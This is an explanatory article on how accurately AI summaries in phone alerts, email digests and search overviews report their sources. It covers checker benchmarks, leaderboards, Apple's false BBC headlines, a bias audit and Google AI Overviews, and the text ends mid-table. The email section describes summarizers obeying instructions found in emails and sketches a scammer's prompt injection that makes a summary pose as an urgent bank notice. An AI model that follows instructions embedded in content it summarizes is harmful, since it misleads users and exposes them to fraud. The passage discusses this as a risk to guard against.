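P(the document supports the claim | document, claim)

A claim usually counts as supported if the checking model gives a probability above 0.5 that the source supports it. Developers have moved towards bigger models and fewer but better training examples. AlignScore has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples written by a larger model.

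The alternative is to give the document and the claim to a large general model with no special training and ask whether the document supports the claim. Si and colleagues compared both approaches on 12 sets of human-labelled claims. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so a checker can't score well by approving every claim.

| Checker | Type | Average over 12 tasks | BBC-style one-line summaries |
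|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Trained | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniCheck | Trained | 80.7 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens | Trained | 86.4 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 86.1 | 72.7 |

FaithLens, Si and colleagues' own checker, has 8 billion parameters. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but it is far cheaper, costing about $0.10 to check 1,200 claims compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Both did worst on the one-line summaries, which are the part of the test most like a phone alert.

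To train FaithLens, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge existing labelled claims and explain each verdict. They discarded examples where the verdict disagreed with the label or the explanation didn't help a smaller model, and also filtered for variety, which cut the set from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Skipping the filtering lowered the final score to 81.2, so the discarded examples were harmful. In a second stage, the model earned rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untuned Llama model to the correct verdict. The explanations are useful to anyone who has to fix the summary. But GPT-4.1 rated their quality only in cases where FaithLens was right, so the ratings don't show how convincing its explanations of wrong verdicts are.

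General models can grade a text's faithfulness instead of answering yes or no. Malin and colleagues tried a five-point scale and a score based on the model's confidence in its own verdict. The scale matched human judgements better for short answers, with a correlation of 0.815, while the confidence score did slightly better for long ones. They also cite several studies in which model judges rated texts as faithful too often. The two mistakes in Xu and colleagues' sample were also unfaithful texts rated as faithful.

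One way to improve a judge is to show it mistakes that people have already found. Tamber, Bao and colleagues do this in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* with FaithJudge, whose prompt includes human annotations of other summaries of the same article. This only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it suits a benchmark better than a live product.

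A checker's own errors matter most when unsupported claims are rare. Let r be the true share of unsupported claims, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

r × c + (1 − r) × f

If 2% of summaries contain errors, and an automated checker flags 90% of those but also 5% of the faithful ones, the measured error rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. These input values are invented but plausible. So if the best models on a benchmark make very few errors, their scores may depend more on the checker than on the models.

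### How good are the human labels?

Researchers judge checkers by how well they agree with people, so people's mistakes matter too. Si and colleagues report that 9.1% of the examples in the original versions of their benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, so they used a cleaned version.

People who label summaries may not apply the definition of faithfulness strictly. Most benchmarks have one human label for each summary, and by the strict definition a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it doesn't, the strict label is the minimum of those scores, but someone who judges by overall impression will give a label closer to the mean. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67, and many people would label it faithful.

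*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) tested whether human labels for a summary more closely follow its lowest sentence score or the mean of its sentence scores. Five open models scored every sentence in four benchmarks, and the researchers correlated the human labels with the minimum and with the mean. The mean fitted better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On the largest benchmark, which has 20,000 summaries, the most accurate of the five models gave correlations of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

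One false alarm by a model lowers the minimum to 0 but moves the mean much less, so an error-prone model would make the mean look better even if the people had been perfectly strict. Zhang, Feng and Zhou proved that this can't account for the result as long as the model's error rate per sentence stays below a threshold, which differs between benchmarks. They then checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five models were below the threshold.

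In the four benchmarks, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. An annotator reread a sample and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were real errors. The sample is small, and some of the errors were stray website text that had leaked into a summary.

This complicates comparisons like the one in the table above. The 40% figure is for summaries from LLM-AggreFact, and Si and colleagues took 11 of their 12 tasks from a cleaned version of the same collection. When a lenient label marks an unfaithful summary as faithful, a checker that correctly flags the error loses points. Zhang, Feng and Zhou warn that a model trained to imitate such labels may learn to be lenient too.

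### Leaderboards

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, has run a public *Hallucination Leaderboard* since 2023. By August 2025 the top models had error rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, too close together to distinguish. Vectara therefore launched a harder version in late 2025, with over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine, sport and finance, and about half are technical or otherwise complex.

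Each model gets an article with instructions to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. A checker that Vectara trained itself then scores the summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the field's usual word for unsupported content, and the headline rate is the share of summaries that do. If a model replies that it can't summarize the text, the refusal doesn't count as an error, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model did summarize.

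At the launch, the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Vectara's rate doesn't adjust for length, and a summary with more claims has more chances to contain an error. The stronger models could therefore have higher rates without inventing more per sentence. Length could also explain Vectara's finding that longer articles lead to higher rates. A 20% limit allows a 6,400-token summary of a 32,000-token article, so the rate could rise even if each claim were equally reliable. This may also be why Vectara's result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, who counted facts and found fewer unsupported ones in summaries of long meetings than in summaries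 of short chats.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark asks models for summaries and other long answers based on a document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, designed it to test whether a model can stay accurate while also doing what the user asked. The first version had 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). An answer must first address the request, since a model could otherwise get full marks for one safe sentence. Judges then decide whether the document supports the answer. The first version used three models from different companies as judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and combined their verdicts, which reduces the effect if one of them scores its own maker's models too highly. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%.

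In December 2025 the benchmark became one of four in a larger suite, for which Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 public examples. The other three benchmarks test answers from memory, from web search and about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning contests, runs all the tests and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't train on them. The headline "FACTS Score" is the average accuracy on the four benchmarks, so a model that improved by 10 points on grounding would gain only 2.5 points overall. The separate grounding score is therefore more useful for judging summaries.

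A model's measured hallucination rate can vary widely with the choice of test. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard but 12.5% on Vectara's FaithJudge leaderboard, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The two leaderboards used different texts and different judges, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

### One audit, two headlines

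Rates can differ widely even with the same texts and the same judge. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in Google's search overviews, which contained about 13 claims each. If errors were independent, the share of overviews with no unsupported claim would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

or 22%. The actual share was 41.9%, nearly twice as high.

Part of the gap arises because the overviews varied in length. They contained between 0 and 64 claims, and short ones are much more likely to be free of errors. If half had 6 claims and half had 20, which keeps the average at 13, the error-free share would be the average of 0.89⁶ (50%) and 0.89²⁰ (10%), or about 30%.

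Clustering can explain the rest. Suppose instead that every overview had 13 claims, but that the error rate was 2% in half of the overviews and 20% in the other half. The average would still be 11%. The error-free share would be 77% in the first half and 5% in the second, or 41% overall, almost exactly what the audit found. The real pattern is surely messier, but the data do contain clusters. With independent errors and 13 claims each, only one or two of the 7,491 overviews should have had more than half of their claims unsupported, but 205 did. Some clusters came from the method. Weather pages, for instance, had often changed by the time Xu and colleagues collected them, which made several claims in the same overview look wrong.

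A journalist could therefore take any of these figures from the same audit:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claims that the cited pages don't support | 11.0% |
| Claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58.1% |
| Overviews with more than half of their claims unsupported | 2.7% |

"Google's AI gets one claim in nine wrong" and "most of Google's AI answers contain errors" could both loosely describe the same data, although an unsupported claim may still be true. The share of claims that are unsupported, 11%, is closer to the risk for someone who takes a single fact from an overview. The share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim, 58%, is the right figure for someone who relies on all of it.

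Because of this difference, Vectara's best rate of 3.3%, which is a share of summaries, can't be compared directly with the audit's 11%, which is a share of claims. If those summaries had 13 claims each and errors were independent, 3.3% of summaries would correspond to about 0.26% of claims, roughly a fortieth of the audit's rate. Even then, the rates wouldn't show that AI Overviews are forty times worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because the checking methods differed. Vectara's checker gives one score to a whole summary and may pass one with a single small error, whereas Xu and colleagues checked each claim against web pages that they sometimes couldn't read in full.

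### From benchmark to product

Leaderboards test models rather than the products people use. Google's overviews come from a custom version of Gemini, as Xu and colleagues note, so a public Gemini model's score is only a rough guide to how faithful the overviews are.

The instructions differ too. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge and lets the model decline. A vendor may ask for a friendlier or livelier summary, and adding even one instruction made a large difference in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The length limit is even further from real use. A summary a fifth as long as a long article has far more room for qualifiers such as "alleged" than one line on a lock screen.

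Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding also give the model its source document, so they don't test how well a search overview finds its sources. The search benchmark in the FACTS suite partly tests this, but it uses general models with a search tool, so it can't show which pages Google's system will choose for a given question.

Finally, an average error rate depends on the mix of inputs. Vectara deliberately split its articles almost evenly between simple and complex ones. A model with an error rate of 2% on simple texts and 12% on complex ones would average 7% on an even split, but 3% for someone whose reading is nine-tenths simple. The error rate can also be higher than the benchmark average for phone alerts and group chats, which are short but full of nicknames, jokes and half-finished sentences that are rare in a collection of articles. Researchers can collect search overviews by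 typing in queries, but they can't collect other people's messages, so the real mix is much harder to establish for alerts and digests.

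## Phone alerts and email digests

Apple introduced notification summaries to iPhones with iOS 18.1 in autumn 2024. When one app sends several alerts, the phone stacks them under a summary. Tapping the summary shows the original alerts, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains.

The summary feature works with almost every app, according to MacRumors' user guide *Apple Intelligence*. A stack of messages often comes from one conversation, but a stack of news alerts may contain several unrelated stories that must all be summarized in one line. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each story right 97% of the time. If errors are independent, a line about three stories would be entirely right about 91% of the time, and a line about five stories about 86% of the time.

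### A small model on the phone

The summaries come from a model that runs on the phone, so people's messages don't have to leave it. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes the original version, which had about 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. FaithLens, which only checks summaries, is about three times as large.

At 16 bits per parameter, even a model this small would need about 5.5 GB of a phone's memory. Apple compressed it to an average of 3.7 bits, or about 1.3 GB, by making large groups of parameters share a short list of permitted values. In the next version, Apple (2025) used 2 bits for most of the model, which leaves only four permitted values (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, times a scaling factor). Compression makes a model somewhat worse, and Apple recovers much of the lost quality with adapters, small add-on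 modules that it trains separately.

In return, the model is fast. Apple (2024) reported that on an iPhone 15 Pro, it takes about 0.6 milliseconds to read each token and can write 30 tokens per second. At those speeds, it can read a 200-token stack of alerts and write a 20-token summary in about 0.8 seconds.

Apple's designers wrote specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. The company found that the on-device model was good at summarizing in general but hard to keep to these rules, so it trained a further adapter for the job. The training went roughly like this:

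1. Apple collected emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, outside suppliers and its own staff.
2. A larger Apple model, which runs on servers, wrote summaries of them.
3. Simple rules removed summaries with the wrong length, format or point of view.
4. Other models screened the rest for harder problems, such as claims that the source doesn't imply.
5. The small model's adapter trained on what was left, which was about a tenth of the summaries.

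This avoids one problem that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020: systems learned from journalists' opening lines to add details. But the small model can only learn to be as faithful as the summaries that pass the filters. Entailment models are poor at spotting small distortions, so a summary that omits the word "alleged" could easily end up in the training data.

### Apple's own ratings

Apple built a test set to resemble what its users receive. It sampled 750 responses for each of the three uses and had its own full-time graders, all with degrees in writing-related subjects, compare them with the originals.

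The graders rated each summary good, neutral or poor on five measures: readability, completeness, faithfulness (which Apple calls "groundedness"), whether it followed the specification, and whether it was harmful. A summary counted as good only if all five ratings were good, and as poor if any was poor.

| What the model summarized | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 71.3% | 7.2% |
| Messages | 63.0% | 15.9% |
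| Notifications | 74.9% | 10.0% |

Overall, Apple's model did better than three larger open models, although one of them wrote fewer poor email summaries (4.5%).

A summary could be rated poor for leaving out the main point or breaking a formatting rule, as well as for making a false claim. The graders therefore found at most 10% of notification summaries badly unfaithful. Some of the 15% rated neither good nor poor may contain milder distortions. Summaries of messages did worst, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models make more unsupported claims about everyday chat than about long meetings.

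These ratings are more informative than most public benchmarks because they cover the actual task and include both single items and stacks. However, the published chart doesn't separate the results for single items and stacks. Apple's own employees did the grading, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the same inputs.

The ratings are still awkward for Apple because it published them in July 2024, before it released the feature to the public. If they were accurate, someone who received 20 summarized notifications a day could expect about two poor ones. Apple's overview also acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". It reported that they didn't amplify sensitive content in over 99% of tests designed to make them do so. That is a good result for one phone, but even a failure rate of a small fraction of 1% produces many bad summaries across millions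 of phones.

### False headlines under publishers' names

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, an iPhone displayed a summary under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

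The other two items in the summary, a Syrian mother's hope that Assad would be held accountable and a police raid on the South Korean president's office, were accurate, according to a news report reposted by techyes (2024). A reader who already knew about the raid would have had some reason to trust the rest.

The BBC's report also covered the summary that had turned a *New York Times* alert into "Netanyahu arrested". Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline* reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple the following week to remove the feature. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) quoted the group as saying that generative AI was "still too immature" to give the public reliable information.

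Two more false BBC headlines appeared on Friday 3 January 2025. One said Luke Littler had won the PDC World Championship, a darts tournament, though he had not yet played the final. The other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. iphonewalle's *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) traces the Nadal claim to a story about a Brazilian player.

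Apple first responded publicly the next Monday, more than three weeks after the BBC's complaint. It told the BBC that, rather than pause the feature, it would update the software to "further clarify" when a notification was a summary. Until then, only a small icon had marked summaries. Apple also said that the summaries were optional and that it was improving them with users' feedback, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*.

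Snell (2025) objected to the labelling plan in *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That's not enough*. The objection seems right. Readers would learn from a better label that Apple's software had written the line, but they would still have to open the notification stack to find out what the BBC had written.

Apple paused the feature for news ten days after promising to update it instead. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported on 16 January that the company had switched off summaries for all apps in the News and Entertainment category. For other apps, it put summaries in italics and added a warning in the settings that they could contain errors.

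Apple paused summaries for the apps whose publishers had complained. It kept summarizing messages and emails, even though messages had received the worst ratings in its own tests. A friend whose message is summarized incorrectly can correct the error in the next message, but doesn't have a publisher's means of complaining publicly.

### Where the errors came from

It is impossible to tell how a model changed an alert without the original. In a few cases, the originals, or at least their subjects, are known. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives an example from the writer's own notifications, in which an anti-vaccine lawyer had become a "vaccine lawyer". The report that techyes reposted contains another.

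| Original | Summary | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" | Lost qualifier |
| An anti-vaccine lawyer helps to pick health officials | "vaccine lawyer helps pick health officials" | Lost prefix |
| "that hike almost killed me" | "attempted suicide" | Figure of speech misread |
| A story about a Brazilian tennis player | Rafael Nadal comes out as gay | Wrong name |

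The Netanyahu and lawyer errors are the easiest to explain because both summaries dropped a qualifier, as described earlier. "Anti-vaccine lawyer" is an especially bad phrase to shorten because the summary still looks like a normal headline without the prefix, so a reader has no reason to doubt it.

The friend was exaggerating when they said the hike had nearly killed them. The summary reported the near-death as fact and attributed it to the friend instead of the hike.

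The Nadal error has at least two possible explanations. The model may have replaced an unfamiliar player with one who appeared far more often in its training data, or it may have wrongly attached Nadal's name to the event after finding it in the same story or another alert in the stack. Someone with the original alerts could test this by having the model summarize the Brazilian player's story alone. If the summary still named Nadal and the story didn't mention him, the name must have come from the training data.

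In the Littler case, the BBC alert may have reported his semi-final victory. It would then have contained his name, a win and the name of the championship, so dropping the word "semi-final" would have been enough to produce the error. The claim became true a few hours later, when Littler won the final, but it was still unfaithful to the BBC's reporting because the BBC couldn't have reported a result that didn't exist yet.

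The Mangione error is the best known. It is also the hardest to explain because the BBC didn't publish the original alert or identify the article behind it. An alert about the case would probably have mentioned both Mangione and a shooting, so the model may have got the victim wrong. This is a guess, and the model could also have combined two BBC alerts about different people.

Willison concluded from these cases that it is irresponsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. Apple can't have people review private messages, and reviewing every combination of news alerts that might appear on a phone would be slow and expensive. But an editor has already reviewed each original headline, so showing the headlines unchanged gives readers human-reviewed text without extra work.

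All these examples come from people who noticed an error and thought it worth sharing. People rarely post screenshots of correct summaries, or of small mistakes in a summary about a parcel delivery. The examples are good evidence of the kinds of error that occur, but not of how often errors occur.

### The return in iOS 26

News summaries returned in July 2025 in the fourth test version of iOS 26, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). The public got them with the full release that September.

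The update let users turn on summaries separately for news and entertainment apps, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of the technology site Ars Technica describing the new screen, which showed a red warning to anyone who turned on the news category. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* gives the wording: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify Information."

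Accounts differ on whether users had to opt in. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that news summaries would turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence. Cunningham described a screen that asked users to enable or disable them, and 9to5Mac said the red text appeared when users first enabled the category. The opt-in account is better supported, though details may have changed between test versions.

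The red warning appears during set-up, possibly months before the user sees a false summary. The "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" line on news summaries is better timed because it appears on the notification itself. Neither makes the summaries more accurate, though they might make readers more careful.

It is much less clear how Apple changed the summaries themselves, and 9to5Mac noted that the company hadn't been very forthcoming about it. In its 2025 technical report, Apple wrote that it had improved its training data on grounding for tasks including summarization, which should have improved accuracy. It also compressed the model from 3.7 to 2 bits per parameter, which could have reduced accuracy, although Apple changed its training to compensate.

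*AI summaries reactivated*, from heise online, described odd news summaries in the test version and reported that Apple had only partly solved the problem. But a month after the full release, 9to5Mac had found no new controversies.

That is mildly encouraging, since journalists had every reason to look for another false headline. But the red warning may have discouraged some people from turning the summaries on. The footer also makes a false headline less newsworthy, because it is now obvious that Apple's software wrote it. So complaints could have fallen because the summaries improved, or only because fewer people saw them or were surprised by their errors.

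### Invented words and new models

In May 2026, a Reddit user asked whether anyone else was getting fake words in their summaries. In the attached screenshot, Apple's model had summarized alerts from a weather app as "Imbixtent light rain for the hour". kltechs' *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026), a copy of a Lifehacker article, notes that the user didn't share the original alerts, so nobody can check which word the model shortened or replaced.

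A model can invent a word because many tokens are only pieces of words, and they can be joined in combinations that aren't real words. The correct word may have been "intermittent", which looks similar and often describes light rain. Heavy compression might increase such errors by making the probabilities of the next token less precise, but that is speculation. One screenshot can't establish the cause or show that the problem is common.

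As errors go, "imbixtent" is fairly harmless, because readers can see that something has gone wrong. "Netanyahu arrested" was perfectly good English.

In June 2026, Apple announced new models built with Google. They include another 3-billion-parameter model for phones and, for the most capable devices, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. In Apple's overview of these models, its graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%.

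That suggests a better model, but the results are for general answers, not notification summaries. The overview gives separate results for synthetic voices and dictation but none for summaries, and it doesn't identify which of the new models summarizes notifications. A 20-billion-parameter model might well make fewer errors than a 3-billion-parameter one, so the quality of someone's summaries could depend on the price of their phone.

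*Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, August 2026) reported that Apple's news summaries still carried the red warning. It was discussing a *Wall Street Journal* report that Apple was negotiating with publishers to license up-to-date news for Siri. In September, iOS 27 brought what iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) lists as the next generation of Apple Intelligence, with new features in apps including Messages and Mail. The summaries have continued since the scandal, on newer models, but the best available figures for them are still Apple's 2024 ratings, which describe a model now two generations old.

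### The AI Forensics audit

The largest independent test of Apple's summarizing model looked for social bias. The non-profit AI Forensics published results from three sets of invented texts in February 2026 and also tested a set of real headlines.

Press coverage gave the size of the audit as "more than 10,000" summaries, which is hard to square with AI Forensics' own figure of 70,000 scenarios for one of the tests. The breakdown in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* makes the size clearer:

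| Test | Material | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented stories, 4 versions of each, 10 runs | 8,000 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | Over 70,000 invented scenarios | At least 70,000 if each ran once |
| Other social associations | 900 invented scenarios | At least 900 if each ran once |
| Names | 200 real BBC headlines | At least 200 if each ran once |

If every scenario ran at least once, the total was over 79,000. "More than 10,000" is then true but far too low.

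In the ethnicity test, each story had four versions, each stating a different ethnicity for the main person. The summaries mentioned the person's ethnicity for 53% of White people, 64% of Black people, 86% of Hispanic people and 89% of Asian people. Because the researchers controlled how the versions differed, this is strong evidence that the ethnicity itself affected whether the model mentioned it.

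A checker that compared each claim with the source could pass all 8,000 of these summaries and still miss the bias, because it lies in which true details the model leaves out. The same applies to the BBC headlines, where the summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%.

The pronoun test did look for unsupported claims. Each text mentioned two people with different jobs and then used a pronoun that could refer to either. A correct summary would leave open which person the pronoun meant. Instead, 77% of the summaries picked one person, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as reading "she" as the nurse and "he" as the surgeon.

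Together, the two percentages mean that about 52% of all the summaries in this test made a stereotyped choice (0.77 × 0.67), 25% made a choice that went against the stereotype, and 23% left the pronoun ambiguous. A model that picked at random would follow the stereotype in half of its choices. Gender bias makes the model follow the stereotype more often than that, but most of the unsupported claims would have occurred without any bias, because the model resolves ambiguities that it should preserve.

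The 900 social scenarios covered eight other characteristics, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. In one, a text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and reported that one of the two had tested positive without specifying which. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. In another, one of two panelists didn't know the topic, and the summary identified that person as the panelist with short stature.

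AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a third as many parameters:

| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented an association | 15% | 6% |
| Share of those that followed a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
| Stereotyped inventions as a share of all scenarios | 10.8% | 3.5% |

With 900 scenarios and one run each, Apple's model invented about 135 associations and Gemma about 54, a difference much too large to be chance. The invented associations were stereotyped in 72% of Apple's cases and 59% of Gemma's. With so few cases, that gap could fairly easily be chance, and more runs would settle whether it is.

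The comparison still shows that a small model doesn't have to make this error as often as Apple's does. Gemma might have done better because of its training, or because it wrote vaguer summaries that left less room for mistakes. The published percentages can't show which explanation is right.

#### What the invented texts can show

AppleInsider reported that AI Forensics acknowledged its scenarios were "synthetic constructions" and not natural notifications. AppleInsider thought their biggest flaw was that real messages may rarely contain such ambiguous pronouns.

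This is a serious objection to using the 77% figure as an error rate for real phones, but not to the audit as a whole. Artificial texts can show that a model has a tendency, but not how often it matters in real messages. If one message in 500 contained an ambiguity of this kind (another invented figure), the model would wrongly resolve a pronoun in about 0.15% of summaries, or one in 650. The real rate might be higher or lower, and nobody outside the messaging companies is well placed to measure it.

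People also use context that the test removed. In a real group chat, everyone may know that the nurse is called Sarah, so they know who "she" is. A model that saw only the latest message might still get it wrong, so natural texts could be easier or harder than the invented ones.

AI Forensics reached the model through the tools Apple gives to app developers, so its audit may have tested a slightly different summarizer from the one on the lock screen. Apple's own features run through adapters on top of the base model, according to its 2025 report. An outside app may not use the adapter that Apple trained for notifications, which could reduce the bias or make it worse. To find out, someone would have to send the same texts to a real iPhone as notifications and record what it displayed. That would be slow for 70,000 scenarios but practical for a few hundred.

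The audit may be most useful for showing the limits of Apple's fix. Apple switched off news summaries in January 2025, but that did nothing for messages and emails, where a false claim could be about someone the reader knows. No newsroom will notice and complain if a summary attributes a positive test result to the wrong client.

### Email digests

Email products put their summaries in different places. Gmail and Outlook can place one at the top of a long thread, and Outlook's assistant, Copilot, adds numbered links to the messages it used. Apple Mail also puts short summaries in the inbox, where they replace the first lines of a message, so even a newsletter or receipt outside a thread can get one.

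The most detailed public examples of email errors come from a blogger who collected several in a few days. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) includes an Apple Intelligence summary that reported the shipment of a $427 order, when the order was for a used book that cost $4.27.

The model may not have caused that error. The blogger remarked that people readily understand "this style" of writing dollars and cents, which suggests that the email showed the cents as small raised digits without a decimal point. If the software stripped out the formatting before passing the text to the model, the model would have received "$427" and copied it correctly. By the strict definition, the summary would be faithful to the text it was given. The error would have occurred when the software extracted the text from the email, so fixing it would require a better extraction method rather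 than a better model.

The same blogger took two electric bike rides and received a receipt that added up two amounts. The summary listed three amounts and gave the wrong sum. The model may have mistaken the total for a third ride. A small language model is likely to get some sums wrong, so it would be safer to copy the total already given on the receipt.

Emails can also contain text that a model mistakes for its own instructions. Apple found that its small model tended to follow instructions or answer questions in the text instead of summarizing them. If someone writes "Can you approve this invoice today?", a good summary would be "Asks you to approve an invoice", but such a model might write "Yes, approved". Apple's larger server model didn't behave this way, so Apple used it to write correct summaries of many such texts and added them to the small model's training data.

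Apple discussed this mainly as a quality problem, but it is also a security problem, because anyone who knows someone's email address can send text to the summarizer. A scammer might write an email that instructs the summarizer to describe it as an urgent notice from the recipient's bank. The summary would appear in the mail program's own style, which people may trust more than the scammer's writing.

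Long threads are also hard to summarize because plans change partway through. A meeting may be on Tuesday in the second message and on Thursday in the ninth, and replies often quote earlier messages in full, which repeats the old date. A summary that says Tuesday would match several passages in the thread but could still send someone on the wrong day. Checking each claim against the thread would catch the error only if the checker knew which message was the latest.

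The evidence on how often AI summaries in phone alerts and email digests misreport their sources is mostly anecdotal. Apple rated 7.2% of email summaries from a 2024 model as poor. This is the closest thing to a systematic test of a product, but Apple was rating its own model. Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published comparable ratings for Gmail or Outlook.

Benchmarks help a little. *SmartBench* (2025) tests models in Chinese on 20 tasks based on features that phone makers advertise. Its summarization tasks cover messages, calls, meetings and documents, including emails. These are closer to everyday phone use than news articles are, but the benchmark tests models rather than finished products. It would miss an error like the $427 book if the test supplied clean text with the decimal point in place.

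Researchers could test the products independently, without reading anyone's private mail, by using the Enron archive. It contains hundreds of thousands of real business emails, which American regulators made public after the energy company collapsed. Researchers could send a sample of its threads to test accounts on each service and check the summaries against the originals. Models have probably seen much of the archive in training because it is old and famous, so the researchers would need to change the names, dates and amounts. They would also need to add some modern receipts and newsletters, with their formatting.

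## Search overviews

Google's AI Overviews can fail in more ways than phone alerts can. Apple's software summarizes text already on the phone, but Google's has to find sources first and may select poor ones.

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) outlines the system, and Google adds some details in its guide for website owners. The software determines whether to show an overview, retrieves pages, generates an answer and attaches links. Google hasn't published enough to establish exactly where one step ends and the next begins.

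### From query to answer

Google's systems are supposed to show an overview only when it would add something to the ordinary results and they have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to withhold overviews on dangerous topics and in "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information. If this screening fails, the model may have nothing sound to summarize, or the facts may still be changing. In March 2025, Google wrote that overviews might not appear for current events or breaking stories. Two months later, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) no longer contained that sentence. Overviews now appear for such topics. On the day of the Artemis II launch in April 2026, Xu and colleagues got one for 32.1% of the trending searches they tried, compared with 13.7% over their whole study.

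Google's ranking systems fetch pages from its index of the web, excluding sites whose publishers have opted out. The AI model also writes extra searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds may get an answer that draws on searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These searches find pages that the user's words would have missed. But a page that is a good result for one of them can still be misleading as an answer to the original question.

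Overviews also draw some facts from sources other than web pages. The system uses Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and Xu and colleagues found that overviews take temperatures and forecasts from live weather feeds.

Next, a customized Gemini model writes the answer. It can make any of the errors described earlier, such as dropping a qualifier or filling a gap from memory. Google says that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because it designed them to show only information that good web results support.

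The link beside a sentence in a search overview may not lead to the page the sentence came from, though readers will naturally assume it does. Google says that in AI Mode, its conversational search, models find more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". If overviews work similarly, some links lead to pages that the software found to back up a sentence, not pages that the model read before writing it. Such a page can fail to support the sentence even when the sentence is true.

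### The Washington University audit

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran the largest of the recent audits, whose checking method and headline rates appeared earlier. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected Google's trending searches daily in 19 categories and ran them on Google from a server in Virginia. They used a fresh browser each time so that search history could not affect the results. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews.

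Searches that began with a question word got an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. "How" questions got one 84.3% of the time and "who" questions 47.9%. The rate was 26.6% for searches about health and 7.5% for searches about politics, so Google seems to be more cautious about some sensitive topics than others.

Xu and colleagues could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 of the overviews. These are the results for their five labels, with an example of each:

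| Label | Share of claims | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
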